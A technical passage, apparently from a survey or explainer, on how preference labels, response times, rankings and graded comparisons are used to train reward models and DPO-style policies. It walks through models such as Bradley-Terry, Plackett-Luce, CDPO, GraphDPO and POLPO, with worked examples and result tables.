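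Machine learning researchers have also used response times to estimate strength of preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) reports that response times help most when preferences are strong, which is when choice rates are least precise. In *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025), adding response times to choices significantly improved results on image preferences, and *ResponseRank* (2025) applies response times to reward models. But response times measure how easy a choice was, so they don't answer Whitfill and Slocum's objection. For example, an annotator may need minutes to find a wrong dose but can spot a typo at a glance, even though the wrong dose matters more.

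### One label per pair

Most preference datasets have only one label for each pair, so they don't contain choice rates. Sun, Shen and Ton contrast them with Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different chatbots. It had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chatbots, or more than 26,000 per chatbot. A reward modelling dataset with $N$ responses often has only $N/2$ comparisons, because each response appears in just one. Estimating a separate score for each response would take at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons.

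With one label, the best-fitting gap is infinite, because the pairwise loss keeps falling as the gap grows. If $k$ of $n$ labels favour the first response, the loss is lowest at a gap of $\log\frac{k}{n-k}$, which is finite only if the labels disagree. Repeating the comparison a few times often isn't enough to produce disagreement, since ten labels are unanimous 62% of the time when the true gap is 3.

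Zhu and colleagues show how much damage this can do. In their example, three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The estimate for the first two is accurate. The first option has a 73% chance of winning its single comparison with the third, which makes its estimated lead infinite. It has a 27% chance of losing, which makes the third option appear infinitely better. A policy that maximizes the estimated reward then always picks the third option, even though its true reward is 0. They consider such rarely compared options the root cause of why reward models tend to start getting worse on new data after one pass through the training set.

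More comparisons with other responses don't necessarily help. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites Ford's 1957 proof that separate scores have a finite best estimate only if, however one divides the responses into two groups, each group contains a response that beat one from the other group. Pairs made from a single set of ratings cannot meet this condition. All six pairs from the sky question agree with the order A, B, C, D, so nothing beats A, and A's estimated score goes to infinity.

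In practice, developers keep the scores finite by other means, such as a penalty on large scores. With a penalty of $\lambda g^2/2$, where $g$ is the gap between two scores, a single label produces a gap of 1.6 if $\lambda = 0.1$ and 3.4 if $\lambda = 0.01$. The developer's choice of $\lambda$ determines the size of the gap, which is the same for "A over B" as for "A over D". Zhu and colleagues instead update the labels during training, gradually replacing them with the reward model's own predicted probabilities, so that rarely compared pairs have little influence.

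A reward model can also determine the size of a gap by generalizing across examples. It computes scores from features of the text, so it can pool the labels of similar pairs. If thousands of pairs contrast a polite response with a curt one, and annotators choose the polite one 73% of the time, the model can learn that politeness adds about 1 to the score. Sun, Shen and Ton prove that a neural network's estimated gaps approach the true ones as labels accumulate, if the Bradley-Terry assumption holds and the true reward varies smoothly with the features. Their bound weakens as choice rates approach 0% or 100%, so they recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

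This is the best case for recovering strength from ordinary datasets, but the recovered gaps still reflect how consistently people choose. They can also reflect how the developer made the pairs. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, consider a developer who draws the chosen response from one distribution, $p_+$, and the rejected one independently from another, $p_-$. They prove that the Bradley-Terry model then fits exactly, with the score

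$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}.$$

Suppose the chosen responses come from a strong model and the rejected ones from a weak model. Any response that the strong model writes ten times as often as the weak one gets a score of $\log 10$, or 2.3, whether people would find it slightly or vastly better.

### Why order alone can select the wrong model

Training has to trade off some prompts against others, so the size of each improvement matters. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, one model corrects a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100, and another improves spelling and style on two other prompts, improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but the first is far more valuable overall.

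They prove that no training method that uses only ordinal labels can find the most preferred model in every case. The proof uses two models and two prompts, one medical and one about spelling. The first model answers the medical prompt better, and the second answers the spelling prompt better. One developer cares more about the medical prompt and so prefers the first model, while another cares more about spelling and prefers the second. Both agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so they produce the same labels. A method that receives the same labels must return the same model, which is the wrong one for one of the two developers.

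The theorem concerns the worst case. If one of the available models gives the best answer to every prompt, the order of preference among answers is enough to find it. The proof doesn't establish how often real training involves conflicts between prompts, but Whitfill and Slocum offer some evidence that such conflicts occur. They tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run, and 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, although the average loss fell. DPO evidently improved on some prompts at the expense of others, but a higher loss on a pair doesn't show that the trade-off was bad.

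The theorem also assumes that each label records which response the developer prefers, with no informative noise. If choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, the developer who cares more about medicine would choose the accurate medical answer more consistently than the other, and repeated choices would distinguish them. The case against inferring strength of preference from choice rates therefore depends on the argument about spelling and medical errors, which is plausible but isn't part of the proof.

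Finally, the theorem covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. The developer in the example could settle the question by saying which of the two models is better, and that answer would also be ordinal. This is hard in practice, since Whitfill and Slocum estimate that a person might need weeks to decide between two general-purpose chatbots.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

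Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators how much each improvement is worth to them in money. An annotator chooses the better response and then states the most they would pay to get it instead of the other one. Unlike points on a rating scale, dollars have a fixed meaning, so $5 is worth five times as much as $1. To correct for annotators who generally name larger sums, the researchers divide each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts.

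Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, provided more than 25,000 such judgments on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. The researchers published these judgments as CardinalPrefs. The labelers estimated that naming an amount took 6 to 10% longer than only choosing a response. Only one person gave an amount for each training example, and labelers agreed about 67% of the time on a small separate set. In one pair with a high amount, the worse response to a question about data structures was only a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a low amount, both responses correctly explained the term "nuclear family", but the better one was more formal and informative.

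Nobody actually paid the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues to argue that stated and paid amounts don't differ greatly, but that literature covers ordinary goods rather than chatbot answers.

To train on these amounts, they replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared error. If $w$ is the amount for a pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CDPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)] - w\big)^2\Big].$$

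This method is called Cardinal DPO, or CDPO. The partition function still cancels, as in DPO, but this loss has a finite target of $w/\beta$ for the margin between the implied rewards, and overshooting it raises the loss. The first training step on a pair is also proportional to $w$, so an improvement worth 6 gets six times the weight of one worth 1.

On held-out pairs, CDPO's implied reward gaps predicted the stated amounts with 56% less squared error than DPO's. This suggests the amounts contain a learnable signal, though CDPO had trained on this task and DPO had not. Whitfill and Slocum also observe that the amounts cluster more tightly than a logistic distribution would, and they take this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. This argument is weak because, in Sun, Shen and Ton's derivation, the logistic distribution describes how annotators differ over one pair and does not restrict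 how gaps vary across pairs.

Three experiments test whether CDPO leads to better models:

| Experiment | Source of the strengths | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two models that differ on three prompts | Labelers' stated amounts | 83.3% correct | 90.3% correct |
| Training a 7-billion-parameter model on simulated preferences | A reward model's scores | Baseline | 50% higher mean reward |
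| Training the same model on CardinalPrefs | Labelers' stated amounts | 3.8% wins on Arena-Hard | 5.9% wins on Arena-Hard |

The first is the most direct test. Labelers compared responses to three prompts, stated their amounts, and then said which of two models they preferred overall. Each method set the weight of one model in a mixture of the two, and was correct if it gave more weight to the model the labeler preferred. The methods disagreed in 48 of 401 trials. CDPO was correct in 44 of these and DPO in 16, or 32 and 4 without the 12 ties that counted as correct for both.

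This is good evidence that stated amounts help predict a person's overall preference. The size of the effect is less clear, because the researchers piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results. They also did not train a language model in the experiment.

In the second experiment, the "true" judge was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an existing reward model that Whitfill and Slocum had fine-tuned on CardinalPrefs. It scored pairs of responses from UltraFeedback. CDPO received the difference between the scores, while DPO received only its sign. CDPO earned more reward after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. The same judge provided the training labels and graded the results, so CDPO learned from noiseless measurements of the quantity on which it was tested. The experiment shows that exact preference strengths are valuable when they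 exist, but not whether the amounts people give are accurate enough.

The third experiment used the amounts people stated to train a full model. On held-out pairs, DPO favoured the better response 51.1% of the time and CDPO 51.6%, so neither did much better than chance. When the researchers weighted the pairs by stated amount, DPO scored 52.8% and CDPO 56.7%. CDPO did better than DPO on pairs that differed in substance (47.2% against 44.8%) and worse on pairs that differed in style (55.6% against 66.7%), which fits the aim of putting important improvements first.

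On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that measures wins against GPT-4, CDPO won 5.9% of comparisons and DPO won 3.8%. That is about 55% more wins for CDPO, but only about two more per hundred comparisons. The results also depended heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.01$, CDPO favoured the better response in 65% of held-out pairs and DPO in 50%, but with $\beta = 0.25$ both figures were 34%. Whitfill and Slocum report no error bars for these training runs. They also used Mistral-7B, a model from 2023, so the result is at most weak evidence about current models.

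### When the correct order is enough

Some uses of a reward model don't depend on the size of the gaps between scores. Sun, Shen and Ton call a reward model order-consistent if it ranks responses as the true reward does. Best-of-N sampling requires only order consistency, because the developer keeps whichever of a model's $N$ responses scores highest. Scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2 for the four sky responses select A, and so do their cubes, 8, 1, −1 and −8.

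Cubing the scores would change the result of RLHF, though, because the optimal policy depends on the gaps between scores. A developer also needs those gaps to weigh improvements on different prompts against one another.

A reward model that only needs to rank responses doesn't have to be trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Sun, Shen and Ton propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a single response won or lost its comparison, and using the classifier's log-odds as the score. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six small language models from the Gemma and Llama 3 families, using each reward model to pick the best of 500 responses. They simulated annotators with an existing reward model and added errors to its labels. The classifiers generally did better, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, which is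 rare when humans annotate chatbot responses.

Sun, Shen and Ton also question why annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. Two responses that one model writes to one prompt are often about equally good, so annotators are likely to misorder them. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so under their assumptions annotators should order them correctly more often. In the simulations, reward models learned more from cross-prompt comparisons than from same-prompt comparisons. The advantage was largest when the two responses to each prompt were similar and shrank when they differed widely.

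Cross-prompt comparisons could also reveal something about strength of preference. If an annotator ranks the accurate medical answer first, the dangerous one last, and the two texts that differ by a typo in between, the gap between the medical answers must be larger than the gap between the texts. Other rankings can leave open which gap is larger, such as one that puts both medical answers above both texts.

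It is uncertain whether people can make such comparisons reliably. The simulated annotators had a numerical score for every response, so comparing a poem with a tax answer was no harder for them than comparing two poems. Those scores may not be comparable across prompts, either. If the simulated judge was trained on same-prompt pairs, its training data did not determine how its scores for one prompt should compare with those for another.

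### How often each pair is compared

When preferences fit no set of scores, as in the cases Wills and colleagues describe, a reward model can only approximate them. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training then finds the scores whose predicted choice rates are closest to the real ones, measured by KL divergence and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. If some pairs are much more common than others, this weighting can distort the scores even with unlimited labels. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted choice rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the preferences fitted the model and 6.6 points when they didn't. More data reduced the larger error only slowly, because part of it comes from the model's assumption that preferences fit a set of scores.

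DPO has a similar problem even when people's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) trace it to the assumption, in DPO's derivation, that the policy can take on any probabilities. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing the probability of one response changes others too. If no setting of the parameters reproduces the true reward gaps, DPO finds the closest fit, again weighted by how often each pair appears.

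Their example has three responses, P, Q and R, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. At the start, $\theta = 0$ and each response has a probability of one third. Raising $\theta$ makes P more likely and Q less likely, and lowering it does the reverse.

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and nearly all comparisons are between P and R. People choose P 73% of the time, so DPO raises $\theta$ to about 1 to match that rate. The policy now gives P 67% of the time, R 24%, and Q, the best response, only 9%. The average reward falls from 2 to 1.85, even though every label came from the true preferences. If nearly all comparisons are between P and Q instead, DPO lowers $\theta$ to about −0.5. Q's probability rises to 51% and the average reward to 2.20.

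The same people's preferences can thus produce a better or a worse policy, depending on which pairs the developer shows them. Standard RLHF avoids the problem in this example if its reward model is accurate, because it improves the average reward directly. Real language models have billions of parameters, so responses usually conflict less than in a one-parameter model, but Gopalan and colleagues argue that the mismatch remains.

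Their proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implied reward of each training response. These numbers account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't express, and a penalty keeps them from accounting for the rest. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 25.4% of the questions on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. The experiment used one fixed dataset, so it doesn't show how much of DPO's shortfall came from uneven comparison counts.

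## What is lost when a ranking is split into pairs?

An annotator who ranks all the responses to a prompt compares every pair once, so comparison counts within the prompt are even. Developers then split the ranking to train on preference pairs. A ranking of four responses is one of 24 possible orders and contains six pairs. Keeping only the pair of best and worst responses, "A over D", leaves 12 of the 24 orders possible. Keeping all six pairs preserves the whole order, but a loss that treats them as six separate judgements ignores that they came from one ranking. How much this matters depends on how rankings vary between annotators.

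### The Plackett-Luce model

The usual assumption about this variation is the Plackett-Luce model. Each response has a strength, $e^{r(x,y)}$. The annotator picks the best response with a probability proportional to its strength, then picks the best of the remaining responses in the same way, and so on to the end. If $y_1, \dots, y_K$ are the responses from best to worst, the ranking has probability

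$$p(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

Suppose three responses, a, b and c, have strengths of 4, 2 and 1. The chance that a comes first is 4/7, and the chance that b then beats c is 2/3, so the ranking a, b, c has probability 8/21, or 0.381. With only two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry, which gives a chance of 4/6 that a beats b, 4/5 that a beats c, and 2/3 that b beats c. Multiplying these three as if they were independent gives 0.356.

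The two figures differ because comparisons within a ranking constrain one another. If a is above b and b is above c, then a must be above c. Three separate judgements could form a circle, with a over b, b over c and c over a. With these strengths, independent judgements would do so 18% of the time. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) describes an equivalent version of the model, in which the annotator forms one noisy impression of each response and sorts the impressions. The comparisons are dependent because an impression of b that is too favourable helps b in both of its comparisons.

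### When splitting does little harm

If annotators rank every response and follow the Plackett-Luce model, ignoring the dependence between pairs doesn't bias the estimated scores. In the example, a is above b in three of the six possible rankings, and their probabilities of 0.381, 0.190 and 0.095 add up to 0.667, the Bradley-Terry rate of 4/6. *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Han and Xu, 2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the pairs recovers the true scores as rankings accumulate, under mild conditions on who is compared with whom. The fitted scores reproduce each item's average rank, which the dependence between pairs does not change.

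Splitting rankings into pairs loses some precision. Han and Xu simulated about 5,800 rankings of three to six items, drawn from a pool of 200. The standard error of a score was 0.124 when they fitted the Plackett-Luce model to whole rankings and 0.131 when they split the rankings into all their pairs. A developer who splits would need about 12% more rankings for the same precision. Using only the top choice from each ranking gave a standard error of 0.220, so matching the precision of whole rankings would take more than three times as many. Ziegler and colleagues collected only top choices when they asked annotators to pick the best of four texts.

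*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jiao and Jordan, 2023) similarly compares a reward model fitted to whole rankings with one fitted to the pairs split from them. Both converge to the true reward if it is a linear function of known features, but the model fitted to whole rankings is asymptotically more efficient. When a learner chooses which items to show, seeing the top $m$ places instead of only the winner cuts the number of queries needed to find the best item by a factor of about $m$, as Saha and Gopalan (2019) prove in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*.

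The dependence between pairs has a larger effect on how certain the estimates appear. If $K$ responses are equally good, the number of comparisons that a given response wins has a variance $(K+1)/3$ times as large as it would if the comparisons were independent. For a ranking of nine responses, the factor is 3.3, so treating the 36 pairs as independent judgements makes the result look more certain than it is.

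Ouyang and colleagues had a related problem when training InstructGPT's reward model. Their contractors ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt, which produced between 6 and 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because the same response could appear in as many as eight updates. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and dividing their total loss by the number of pairs, which also improved accuracy on held-out comparisons. This took less computation too, since the model had to score each response only once to compute the loss on all the pairs. The loss was still pairwise, so the change fixed the repeated updates without modelling the dependence between pairs.

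Splitting rankings into pairs can work better than fitting whole rankings if people don't follow the Plackett-Luce model. The model assumes that the relative chances of picking two responses don't depend on what else is in the list, which is doubtful when one language model has written several similar responses. Suppose a list contains two near-copies of one response and a different response, b. Two thirds of annotators put both copies above b, and the rest put both below. Each copy beats b in two thirds of the comparisons, so fitting the pairs correctly gives each copy twice the strength of b. Fitting a Plackett-Luce model to the whole rankings gives each copy 2.73 times the strength of b, because the fit treats the second copy's place as additional evidence.

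### When splitting misleads

Pairs become misleading if the ranking determines which of them enter the data, as happens when only the best and worst responses are paired. In the example with strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the pair "a over c" enters the data only when the ranking is a, b, c, which has probability 8/21, and "c over a" only when it is c, b, a, which has probability 1/21. So a appears to beat c eight times as often as it loses, when the true ratio is four.

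The same calculation for other rules gives these estimates from unlimited data:

| Pairs kept from each ranking | Estimated strengths of a, b and c |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 4, 2, 1 |
| Best against a random other | 4, 2, 1 |
| Every other response against the worst | 5.8, 2.1, 1 |
| Best against worst | 8, 2.4, 1 |

Azari Soufiani and colleagues found the general condition, which Khetan and Oh restate. A rule that compares the response in a given place with any lower response must compare it with all lower responses, weighting them equally. Zephyr's conversion rule meets this condition on average because it chooses the lower response at random, but comparing only the best response with the worst does not. Every rule in the table still puts the three responses in the correct order. Khaki and colleagues found that Zephyr's rule and best against worst produce similar models, so the exaggerated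 gaps may matter little in practice.

The same problem arises with partial orders, which leave some pairs undecided. An annotator who only names the worst of three responses provides two pairs, "every other response against the worst", and the third row of the table shows the resulting error. Khetan and Oh give a larger example with six items. Item a is the best, followed by b, c and d, then e, then f. Item b is better than c, but d is not compared with either. This order settles 13 of the 15 possible pairs, and weighting all 13 equally leads to errors that remain however many people provide such orders.

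The condition for a correct estimate allows only comparisons between an item whose exact place is known and everything below it. In the example, these are a's five wins and e's win over f. The other seven pairs, including "b over c", must be discarded. Khetan and Oh show how to weight the comparisons that remain. As long as all of one item's comparisons count equally, any choice of weights gives the right answer with enough data, but some choices need much less.

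Adding up the Plackett-Luce probabilities of every full ranking that fits the partial order is an alternative that discards nothing. Only three rankings fit the six-item example, because d can come before b, between b and c, or after c. But if a person reports only which item came tenth, the nine items above it can be in 362,880 orders. The computation this requires was the original reason for splitting partial orders, though it is modest for the four to nine responses that developers usually collect for each prompt.

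Khetan and Oh assume that the developer decides in advance which places an annotator will report. But whether two responses tie depends on the responses themselves, so their guarantee doesn't automatically cover rankings made from tied ratings.

### Training the policy on whole rankings

DPO extends directly to rankings. Replacing each reward in the Plackett-Luce formula with $\beta$ times the implied reward, as DPO does for pairs, gives the loss

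$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{\beta h_\theta(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{\beta h_\theta(x,y_j)}}\right].$$

The partition function cancels because it multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same amount. With two responses, the loss reduces to the ordinary DPO loss.

Several methods change this loss. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) introduces f-RPO, which uses high-ranked responses as good examples and low-ranked ones as bad examples, with weights that depend on rank. It trains the policy to separate the two groups, using a statistical divergence to measure the separation. The versions that use total variation and reverse KL perform best.

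The losses differ in how they distribute the first training step. All implied rewards are then zero, so the size of the push on each response depends only on its place in the ranking. For the ranking A, B, C, D, these are the pushes relative to the one on A, where a negative number means that the response becomes less likely:

| Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
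| DPO, all six pairs | 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −1 |
| Plackett-Luce | 1 | 0.56 | −0.11 | −1.44 |
| f-RPO, total variation or reverse KL | 1 | 0.50 | −0.22 | −1.28 |

Under Plackett-Luce, A takes part in only one choice, while D loses all three, including the last one against C alone. The training loss therefore pushes D's score down more than it pushes A's up, and it barely changes C's.

Other methods address particular weaknesses of rankings. LiPO, an early listwise method, uses a loss from research on search engines. It keeps the pairs but weights each one by how much swapping the two responses would damage the ranking, so mistakes near the top count most. In λ-DPO, Sun and colleagues replace the ranking with a target share for each response, such as 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and train the policy so that its implied rewards reproduce those shares. This gives training a finite target, whereas the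 Plackett-Luce loss keeps falling as the gaps between implied rewards grow. λ-DPO beat DPO on average across six benchmarks with all four models tested, but it also mixes several criteria, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of using lists.

In *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) address errors in the ranking by blending the usual loss with the loss on the worst possible ranking. They prove that this worst ranking is the reverse of the order given by the policy's current implied rewards. The worst-case loss grows as those rewards spread out, so it discourages the policy from fitting any one ranking too confidently.

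Two further methods handle ties and undecided pairs. GraphDPO, from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, represents the known preferences as a graph, with an arrow from each response to every worse one. For each response $i$ that beats at least one other, the loss is the negative log-probability of choosing it from a set made up of itself and the responses it beats:

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\beta h_i}}{e^{\beta h_i} + \sum_{j \text{ worse than } i} e^{\beta h_j}}.$$

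No arrow connects tied responses, so the loss never requires the model to rank one above the other. For a ranking without ties, the average of these losses is the Plackett-Luce loss divided by a constant.

*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) introduces POLPO, a method for tasks with several pass-or-fail checks. POLPO calculates the exact probability of a partial order by adding up the probabilities of all the full rankings that fit it. In coding tasks, one program beats another if it passes every test that the other passes and at least one more. If the first program passes tests 1 and 2, the second passes only test 3, and the third passes only test 1, the first beats the third, but the second can't be compared with either. Counting passed tests would also rank the first above the second, although each passes a test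 that the other fails. In the paper's coding experiments, calculating the exact probability added less than 0.1% to training time.

### Do whole rankings train better models than pairs?

The controlled comparisons with pairwise DPO all use rankings made from model-generated scores or automatic tests, not by people. Turning scores into a ranking already discards the gaps between them. In the data that Haldar and colleagues collected, the best and worst of five responses typically differed by about 18 points on the reward model's scale, while neighbours in a ranking could be only half a point apart. The comparisons can show whether a loss makes good use of an order, but a developer with such scores could also have trained on them directly.

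Haldar and colleagues made the closest comparison between splitting a ranking and using it whole. They had models of various sizes write five responses to each of 4,000 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked the responses with a reward model. After dropping prompts with ties or small gaps, they trained on 1,675 rankings. Each step of DPO used 160 pairs, and each step of Plackett-Luce training used 16 rankings of five, which also contain 160 pairs. They used Spearman's correlation to measure how well the policy's average log-probability per token ordered the responses to 369 new prompts. The correlation is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

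| Model | Before training | DPO on pairs | Plackett-Luce | f-RPO, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.113 | 0.165 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.043 | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.154 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.439 | 0.448 | 0.453 | 0.483 |

Using whole rankings helped slightly, though the difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter model was within the margin of error over five runs. Changing the loss to f-RPO made a much larger difference. A model that orders existing responses correctly doesn't necessarily write good ones. After Plackett-Luce training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won only 48.6% of comparisons with its untrained version, as judged by GPT-4.1 mini. When trained with the total-variation version of f-RPO, it won 55.3%.

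Wu and colleagues found that the result depends on model size. They trained models on UltraFeedback's rankings of four responses, made from GPT-4's scores, and measured agreement with held-out rankings by Kendall's tau, another rank correlation. DPO scored 0.298 and Plackett-Luce 0.288 with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but with the 8-billion-parameter version, DPO scored 0.316 and Plackett-Luce 0.362.

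Whole rankings had a clearer advantage when the labels were badly wrong. When Wu and colleagues moved a worse response to the top of every training ranking, DPO's score fell to about 0.04 for both models, while Plackett-Luce scored 0.119 for the small model and 0.103 for the large one. This is consistent with a wrong winner doing more damage to a single pair than to a full ranking, whose remaining places still contain correct comparisons. The robust version scored higher still, at 0.154 and 0.146, but with correct labels it scored 0.012 to 0.015 lower than ordinary Plackett-Luce.

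In another experiment, the policy generated new responses throughout training and a reward model ranked them. Ranking four responses instead of two did not help on its own. GPT-4 preferred the large model's answers to the dataset's chosen responses 23.8% of the time after training on lists of four and 25.0% after training on pairs. With the robust loss at its best setting for each, the figures were 28.9% for lists and 27.7% for pairs. Wu and colleagues suggest that longer lists provide more information but also require the reward model to make finer distinctions, which it gets wrong more often.

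The results for GraphDPO and POLPO show how much depends on which pairs DPO receives. Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt and gave DPO only one pair, the best against the worst. Yamashita and colleagues also sampled eight but gave DPO every pair that the tests decided. The benchmarks cover school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (APPS and MBPP) and following several instructions at once (IFM5), and the figures are percentages of success:

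| Benchmark and study | Pairs given to DPO | DPO | GraphDPO | POLPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Liu and colleagues | One per prompt | 87.1 | 92.4 | |
| APPS, Liu and colleagues | One per prompt | 68.4 | 72.9 | |
| APPS introductory problems, Yamashita and colleagues | All decided pairs | 21.7 | 21.8 | 25.9 |
| MBPP with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, Yamashita and colleagues | All decided pairs | 39.7 | 41.3 | 44.7 |
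| MBPP with a 4-billion-parameter model, Yamashita and colleagues | All decided pairs | 66.3 | 65.9 | 67.9 |
| IFM5, Yamashita and colleagues | All decided pairs | 61.0 | 59.6 | 61.3 |

GraphDPO's lead of 4 to 5 points over DPO mostly disappears when DPO trains on all the pairs. This suggests that much of the lead came from using more of the eight responses, although the two studies used different models and training settings. Ties also affected the results, because a GSM8K answer is either right or wrong and a strict ranking of eight answers has to put the correct ones in an arbitrary order. A Plackett-Luce method that did this scored 88.8%, only 1.8 points above DPO with a single pair, and it scored slightly below DPO on a harder mathematics test.

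POLPO's lead over DPO when both use the same pairs is better evidence that modelling the pairs jointly can help. The lead is 5 points on MBPP with the small model, averaged over three training runs, but only 1.7 points with the larger model and 0.3 on IFM5. The APPS figures come from a single run. The errors Khetan and Oh describe can't directly explain the gains, because their theory concerns people whose rankings vary at random, whereas a program passes or fails the same tests every time.

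## How can training on pairs keep the strength of each preference?

Unlike a ranking, graded comparisons of the four sky responses show, at least roughly, that B is nearly as good as A while D is far worse. But developers usually drop the grades and train only on which response was chosen. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, training on the grades has improved some models but hasn't become standard practice.

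### Margins, weights and soft labels

Let $g = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$ be the gap between the two responses' scores, so that the ordinary pairwise loss is $-\log\sigma(g)$. A developer can add the grade to this loss as a margin $\delta$, a weight $s$ or a soft label $q$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(g-\delta)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{weight}} = -s\,\log\sigma(g)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -q\log\sigma(g) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-g)$$

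Meta used margins for *Llama 2*. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the weight and calls the result scaled Bradley-Terry. A soft label replaces the certain choice with a probability between 0 and 1. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) credits its use for grades to Gunter and colleagues (2024). All three losses also work with DPO, where $\beta$ times the difference between the implied rewards replaces $g$.

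The pairs "A much better than D" and "A slightly better than B" can be given margins $\delta$ of 3 and 1, weights $s$ of 3 and 1, or soft labels $q$ of 0.95 and 0.75. The push on a pair is the rate at which its loss falls as the gap $g$ widens. It equals $\sigma(\delta-g)$ with a margin, $s\,\sigma(-g)$ with a weight and $q-\sigma(g)$ with a soft label. Each cell below lists the number for the "much better" pair first, then the number for the "slightly better" pair. The last column assumes that 73% of annotators choose A in both pairs and the rest choose the other response with the same grade.

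| Loss | Push at a gap of 0 | Push at a gap of 3 | Best-fitting gap with 73% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.05, 0.05 | 1.0, 1.0 |
| Margin | 0.95, 0.73 | 0.50, 0.12 | 3.5, 1.6 |
| Weight | 1.50, 0.50 | 0.14, 0.05 | 1.0, 1.0 |
| Soft label | 0.45, 0.25 | 0.00, −0.20 | 0.9, 0.5 |

With a margin of 3, the gap between the two responses has to be 3 points larger to reach the same loss as without a margin. The "much better" pair gets only 1.3 times the push of the other pair at first, but this ratio rises to 4.2 when both gaps are 3 and approaches 7.4 as they grow.

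A weight of 3 has the same effect as putting three copies of the pair in the dataset, so the push is always three times as large. The best-fitting gap stays at 1.0 when both sides use the same grade, because the weight multiplies the labels on both sides. If the majority calls A "much better" than D and the minority calls D only "slightly better", the gap rises to 2.1. Weights also matter when the model can't fit every pair or when training stops early, because the heavier pairs then take priority.

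A soft label sets a finite target of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ for the gap between the two scores, which is 2.9 for the "much better" pair and 1.1 for the other. If the gap exceeds the target, training pulls the scores back together, whereas with the ordinary loss a single label leads to an infinite gap. The squared error that Whitfill and Slocum fit to stated amounts of money also has a finite target.

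### Do margins and offsets help?

To test whether a margin helps, Meta trained the Llama 2 helpfulness reward model with no margin, with small margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for its annotators' four grades, and with large margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The figures show how often each version gave the higher score to the response that annotators had chosen:

| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
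|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

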